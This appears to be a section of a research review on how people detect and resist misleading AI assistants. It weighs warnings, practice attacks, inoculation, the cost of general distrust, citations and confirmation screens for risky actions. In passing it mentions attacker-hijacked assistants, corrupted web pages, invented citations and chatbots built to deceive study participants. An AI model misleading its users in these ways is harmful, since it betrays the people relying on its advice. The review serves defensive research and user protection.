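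People in Orchinik and Rand's experiments read the warning just before the conversation, so the results don't show how long its effect lasts. Repeating it in every chat could backfire. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that survey respondents disliked vague language about AI making mistakes, and advises against repeating such language to regular users. Their dislike doesn't prove the warnings fail, but people get used to warnings they see often.

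### Would practice attacks work better?

A practice attack is a harmless deception followed by an explanation of how it worked. Li and colleagues recommend such attacks as a "security flight simulator" for assistant users. In their experiment, over 90% of participants who perceived a risk said afterwards that they would be more cautious, but the researchers did not test them again. The figure also excludes participants who noticed nothing, who most needed the lesson. Those who did notice were more likely to have had a bad experience with AI before (81% against 65%), so some may already have been cautious.

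Research on misinformation gives some reason to expect practice to help. Psychologists call it inoculation when people are shown weakened examples of manipulation so that they can resist the real thing. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments, with 37,075 participants, in which inoculation improved people's ability to tell good information from bad without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but got better at judging what was true only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used static material such as social media posts, not conversations.

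*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that people need to experience AI's failures as well as read about them. It cites a game in which players built more resistance by producing misinformation than other people did by seeing examples of it. In the AI Watchdog experiment, however, writing a manipulative message had no detectable benefit beyond that of the briefing, although groups of 30 were too small to detect anything but a large benefit.

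People can also practise without being tricked. *ImmuniFraug* (2026) describes a chatbot that plays a fraudster for up to five rounds and then explains its tactics. Students are told beforehand that the exercise is educational and can type a keyword to end it at any time. Like an announced phishing drill, this avoids most of the ethical problems of a surprise test but can't show whether students would notice a real fraud.

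No study seems to have exposed people to misleading assistants and then tested them again weeks or months later. The closest is a study of AI-generated faces, *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), which retested 342 people five months after teaching them to spot fakes. Average accuracy had changed by between −7.3 and +6.4 percentage points, depending on the kind of fake, training and test, and neither extreme was statistically significant. So people can retain this kind of skill for months. But the participants knew they were looking for fakes, whereas an assistant user has to think of checking, which is the harder part if phishing is a similar case.

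The trial proposed earlier could easily include a similar delayed test. Half of the participants would face practice attacks, and the other half would do the same tasks with an honest assistant. Three months later, everyone would face new planted suggestions mixed with genuine advice. If practice cut the failure rate from 20% to 10%, about 200 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If practice helped as little as phishing training does, the trial would need thousands of people.

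### The cost of general distrust

The genuine advice matters because a warning can reduce deception simply by making people ignore their assistant. Suppose a user and an assistant disagree 1,000 times, and the assistant's advice is good in 900 cases and harmful in 100. A warning makes the user less willing to follow any of it:

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed | 80% (720 cases) | 66% (594 cases) |
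| Harmful advice followed | 40% (40 cases) | 25% (25 cases) |

The warning has prevented 15 harmful decisions, but also 126 good ones. The user is no better at telling good advice from bad, since d' is about 1.1 both before and after the warning. The warning is still worthwhile if, on average, a harmful decision would have hurt the user more than eight times as much as a good one would have helped. That could be true if the harmful advice would have emptied a bank account and the good advice was about restaurants.

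A better intervention would improve what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly. This has proved difficult. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer logic questions and estimate how many beans were in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. The advice was equally likely to be good or bad. Some participants saw a reminder to verify it, some saw its uncertain words highlighted, and some got the reasoning without the answer.

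On the logic questions, highlighting and the unstated answer helped people reject bad advice, but people also seemed to follow less of the good advice. Only the reminder made them better at telling good advice from bad. None of the three methods improved this ability on the jars, so the reminder may not work on other tasks either.

Even without warnings, people reject some good advice. In the quiz games in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of their chances to correct a mistake with an AI's help. When they were right to begin with, the AI misled them 1.7% of the time. For teams like these, more distrust could easily do more harm than good.

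Neither DISARM nor the political warning was tested with an honest assistant, so their effect on how people respond to good advice is unknown. In the DISARM study, general trust in AI fell in both groups after participants learned what the chatbot had been doing. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust, but someone can report the same trust as before and still reject more good advice. Researchers therefore need to measure whether people follow good advice, as well as how much they trust AI.

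### Protection that asks less of the user

Showing sources makes checking easier. Blanchard and colleagues found that citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. But sources help only users who open them, and in one of Li and colleagues' attacks the assistant invented its citations. Telling users where a particular assistant tends to fail also looks promising. In one study, this improved error detection and appropriate reliance in three domains.

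A second assistant could check the first, but its agreement might be misleading. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time when two AIs agreed on a wrong one. Two assistants that had read the same corrupted web page would probably also agree on a wrong answer, so the second should use different sources.

Asking for confirmation before risky actions is probably a better use of people's attention than warning them about every suspicious sentence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which an interface that temporarily blocked risky actions made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. An assistant could interrupt only before it makes a payment, shares a password or changes a supplier's bank details. The confirmation screen should show the original email and the old account number next to the new one, so the user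 doesn't have to rely on the assistant's summary. Separate software should produce that screen, because an attacker who controls the assistant could otherwise control the screen too.

Jones and colleagues found that timely feedback on accuracy can help people discount an unreliable assistant, although many of their participants kept following one they had rated as unreliable. Feedback offers less protection when an attacker hijacks an assistant with a good record.

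Companies can also do more to prevent misleading answers, for example by having assistants draw on verified information or staff review some answers before users see them. They may have a legal reason to do so. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.
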